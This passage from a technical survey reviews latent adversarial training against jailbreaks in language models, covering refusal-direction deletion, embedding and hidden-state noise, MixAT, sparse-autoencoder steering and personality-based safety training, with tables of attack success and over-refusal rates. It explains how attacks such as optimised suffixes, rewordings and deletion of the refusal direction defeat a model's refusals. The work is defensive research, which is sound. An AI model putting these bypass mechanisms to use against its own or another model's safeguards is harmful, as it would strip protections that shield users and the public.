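The printed training formula differs slightly from the text, which describes removing the direction. The formula subtracts the whole difference between the two averages from every harmful request, so it is additive noise rather than a mask. This moves the average harmful request exactly to the average harmless one, but a request with only a weak component in this direction would overshoot. A true deletion would leave that request with no component in the direction.

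Yu and colleagues remove the direction from the hidden states in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. Changing a single layer might not be enough, because later layers can add the direction back to the residual stream. During training, they remove it on a random half of the harmful requests and still train the model to refuse them. They don't alter the hidden states when the model is in use.

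### Why the direction might stand in for the worst noise

Yu and colleagues give evidence that real jailbreaks work in a similar way. Four attacks shifted the hidden states of harmful requests away from the refusal direction, much more consistently than expected by chance. Resetting the hidden states' component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests largely stopped the attacks from working.

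The claim that the deletion approximates the worst possible noise has weaker support. The evidence is a comparison with 99 random directions of the same length, in which the refusal direction was among the most harmful when taken from the last few layers. But random noise approximates adversarial noise poorly, so a direction can be more harmful than 99 random ones and still be far less harmful than the worst.

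The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, in percent except for the last column, which counts forward and backward passes per training step. The second column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered, so low numbers mean over-refusal. The next three columns give attack success rates.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | Optimised suffix | Rewording by another model | Direction deleted | Passes |
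|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.2 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | – |
| Refusal training | 96.4 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1 / 1 |
| Suffixes of real tokens (R2D2) | 90.2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding noise | 96.6 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11 / 11 |
| Targeted hidden noise | 98.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11 / 11 |
| Refusal direction removed | 97.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 / 1 |

No method was best against every attack. Hidden noise gave the most protection against optimised suffixes, and removing the direction during training gave the most against rewording. Only the model trained without the direction was still well protected when the direction was deleted. Training it also took far fewer passes than the other adversarial methods, because computing the averages requires no gradient search. The comparison with hidden noise isn't fully controlled, because Yu and colleagues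 used a model released by Sheshadri and colleagues instead of training their own.

The model could still fail when an attack made it answer in another language or in an unusual style of English. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because they calculated the direction from a narrow set of harmless requests, and that a more varied set might help.

### Refusal after training on additive noise

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how additive noise changes the refusal direction. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with versions trained on embedding noise and on noise at the fourth layer, using Casper and colleagues' untargeted method. They then deleted each model's own refusal direction and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

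The model trained on embedding noise still refused 38.1% of the requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the one trained on hidden noise. Hidden noise therefore protected against deletion much less than embedding noise did. It is unclear whether hidden noise made the model worse than the original, because the confidence intervals for those two models overlap.

Training on hidden noise made refusal more concentrated, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread over more directions. They calculated the difference in activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation lay along the two main directions. The share was 74% after training on hidden noise, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on embedding noise. The direction from the hidden-noise model was also the most effective one to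 delete in all three models.

This may also explain why training with hidden noise gave so little protection against deletion in Yu and colleagues' experiments, although those used targeted noise at several layers of a different model. Additive noise of limited size can weaken a strong refusal signal without removing it. A model could resist such noise by concentrating and strengthening the signal, but deletion removes a strong signal as easily as a weak one. This explanation is tentative because Abbas and colleagues tested only one model and one method of deletion. Deleting a direction requires access to the model's hidden states.

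### Adding noise to rephrased requests

Continuous noise covers a region around the original request, but a thorough rewording can fall well outside it. *MixAT* (2025) therefore combines the two. It first has requests rephrased persuasively as ordinary text, then adds embedding noise to the rephrased versions:

x′ + δ, where x′ is a rephrasing of x and δ stays within the budget

This moves the centre of the search to where real attacks are likely to be. Some training batches still use the original request, so the model learns to resist noise around both.

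The paper measures robustness strictly, counting a request as a failure if any one of several attacks succeeds. The table shows results in percent for Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training. To preserve general ability, one of the two versions with hidden noise keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original, and the other trains on harmless conversations.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
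|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 | 56.2 |
| Suffixes of real tokens (R2D2) | 77.5 | 33.6 | 56.1 |
| Embedding noise | 67.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| Hidden noise, original predictions | 97.5 | 93.2 | 55.4 |
| Hidden noise, harmless conversations | 52.5 | 38.4 | 22.9 |
| Rephrased requests | 77.5 | 94.0 | 56.4 |
| Rephrased requests with embedding noise | 15.0 | 74.0 | 55.8 |

Neither rephrasing nor embedding noise gave much protection alone, but together they reduced failures to 15%. Training with both took about as long as with embedding noise alone. Adding suffixes of real tokens reduced failures to 7.5%, but took about eight times as much computation, and the share of harmless requests answered fell to 56.4%.

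The hidden-noise results depended heavily on the settings. One version was barely more robust than the untrained model. The other resisted more attacks, but its MMLU score fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Hidden noise did better on Llama-3-8B, where the model released by Sheshadri and colleagues had a failure rate of 40.0%, compared with 82.5% for embedding noise. It also answered 63.6% of the harmless requests, while the model trained on rephrased requests with noise answered 40.0%.

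Figures for over-refusal are hard to compare between papers. Yu and colleagues reported that the hidden-noise model answered 98.0% of harmless requests, but *MixAT* reports 63.6% for what appears to be the same released model on questions from the same benchmark. The difference probably comes from how the answers were judged or which questions were used.

### Comparisons with steering

Developers can also change the hidden states while the model is in use. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted hidden noise with several such methods on four models. The paper's own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method finds the features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, then shifts them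 back.

Training on hidden noise gave the highest safety on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the autoencoder method kept the model much more useful. It also lets developers adjust the strength of the protection after training, whereas training on hidden noise fixes the balance between safety and usefulness. The models trained on hidden noise had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

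### Training without harmful requests

Over-refusal may come partly from the training data. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained models on 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", instead of harmful requests. They added noise to the embeddings and four other layers to push the model towards agreeing with undesirable statements, and trained it to disagree despite the noise.

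On Qwen3-8B, this brought the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak close to zero. The resulting model refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% for one trained in the usual way with hidden noise. Scores for knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. Training used 1/75 as many examples as the usual method and took minutes on one GPU, but Merzouk and colleagues had to stop it after 30 steps because the model then began to lose general ability. On Llama-3-8B, the usual method was slightly better against some attacks.

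Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the model represents good character and the avoidance of harm in related ways, so strengthening one strengthens the other. The model may instead have simply learned to disagree more, since the main version of the training required it to disagree with every statement. The rise in over-refusal from 53% to 66% fits this explanation but seems too small to account for such a large drop in successful attacks.

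### Reducing the cost of the search

Training on hidden noise takes far less computation than searching for real tokens, but still much more than ordinary training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eight-step search for the noise accounts for about two thirds of the computation. They reduce the computation for both the search and the training in language models that classify text.

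They search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed. They keep the neurons for which the activation times the gradient is largest in absolute value, added up over a set of examples. Park and colleagues used almost the same score to choose which units to switch off in adversarial dropout, whereas here it identifies the units the search needs. Noise found on the smaller copy still works against the full model.

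During training, He and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to the hidden states, restricted to a few directions. The correction has 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Attention layers carry noise from earlier tokens to the last one, so correcting the last token alone isn't enough. He and colleagues therefore correct a stretch of tokens at the end of the text. The correction works best in early or middle layers and is generally ineffective in late ones. Together, the two changes reduce the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness.
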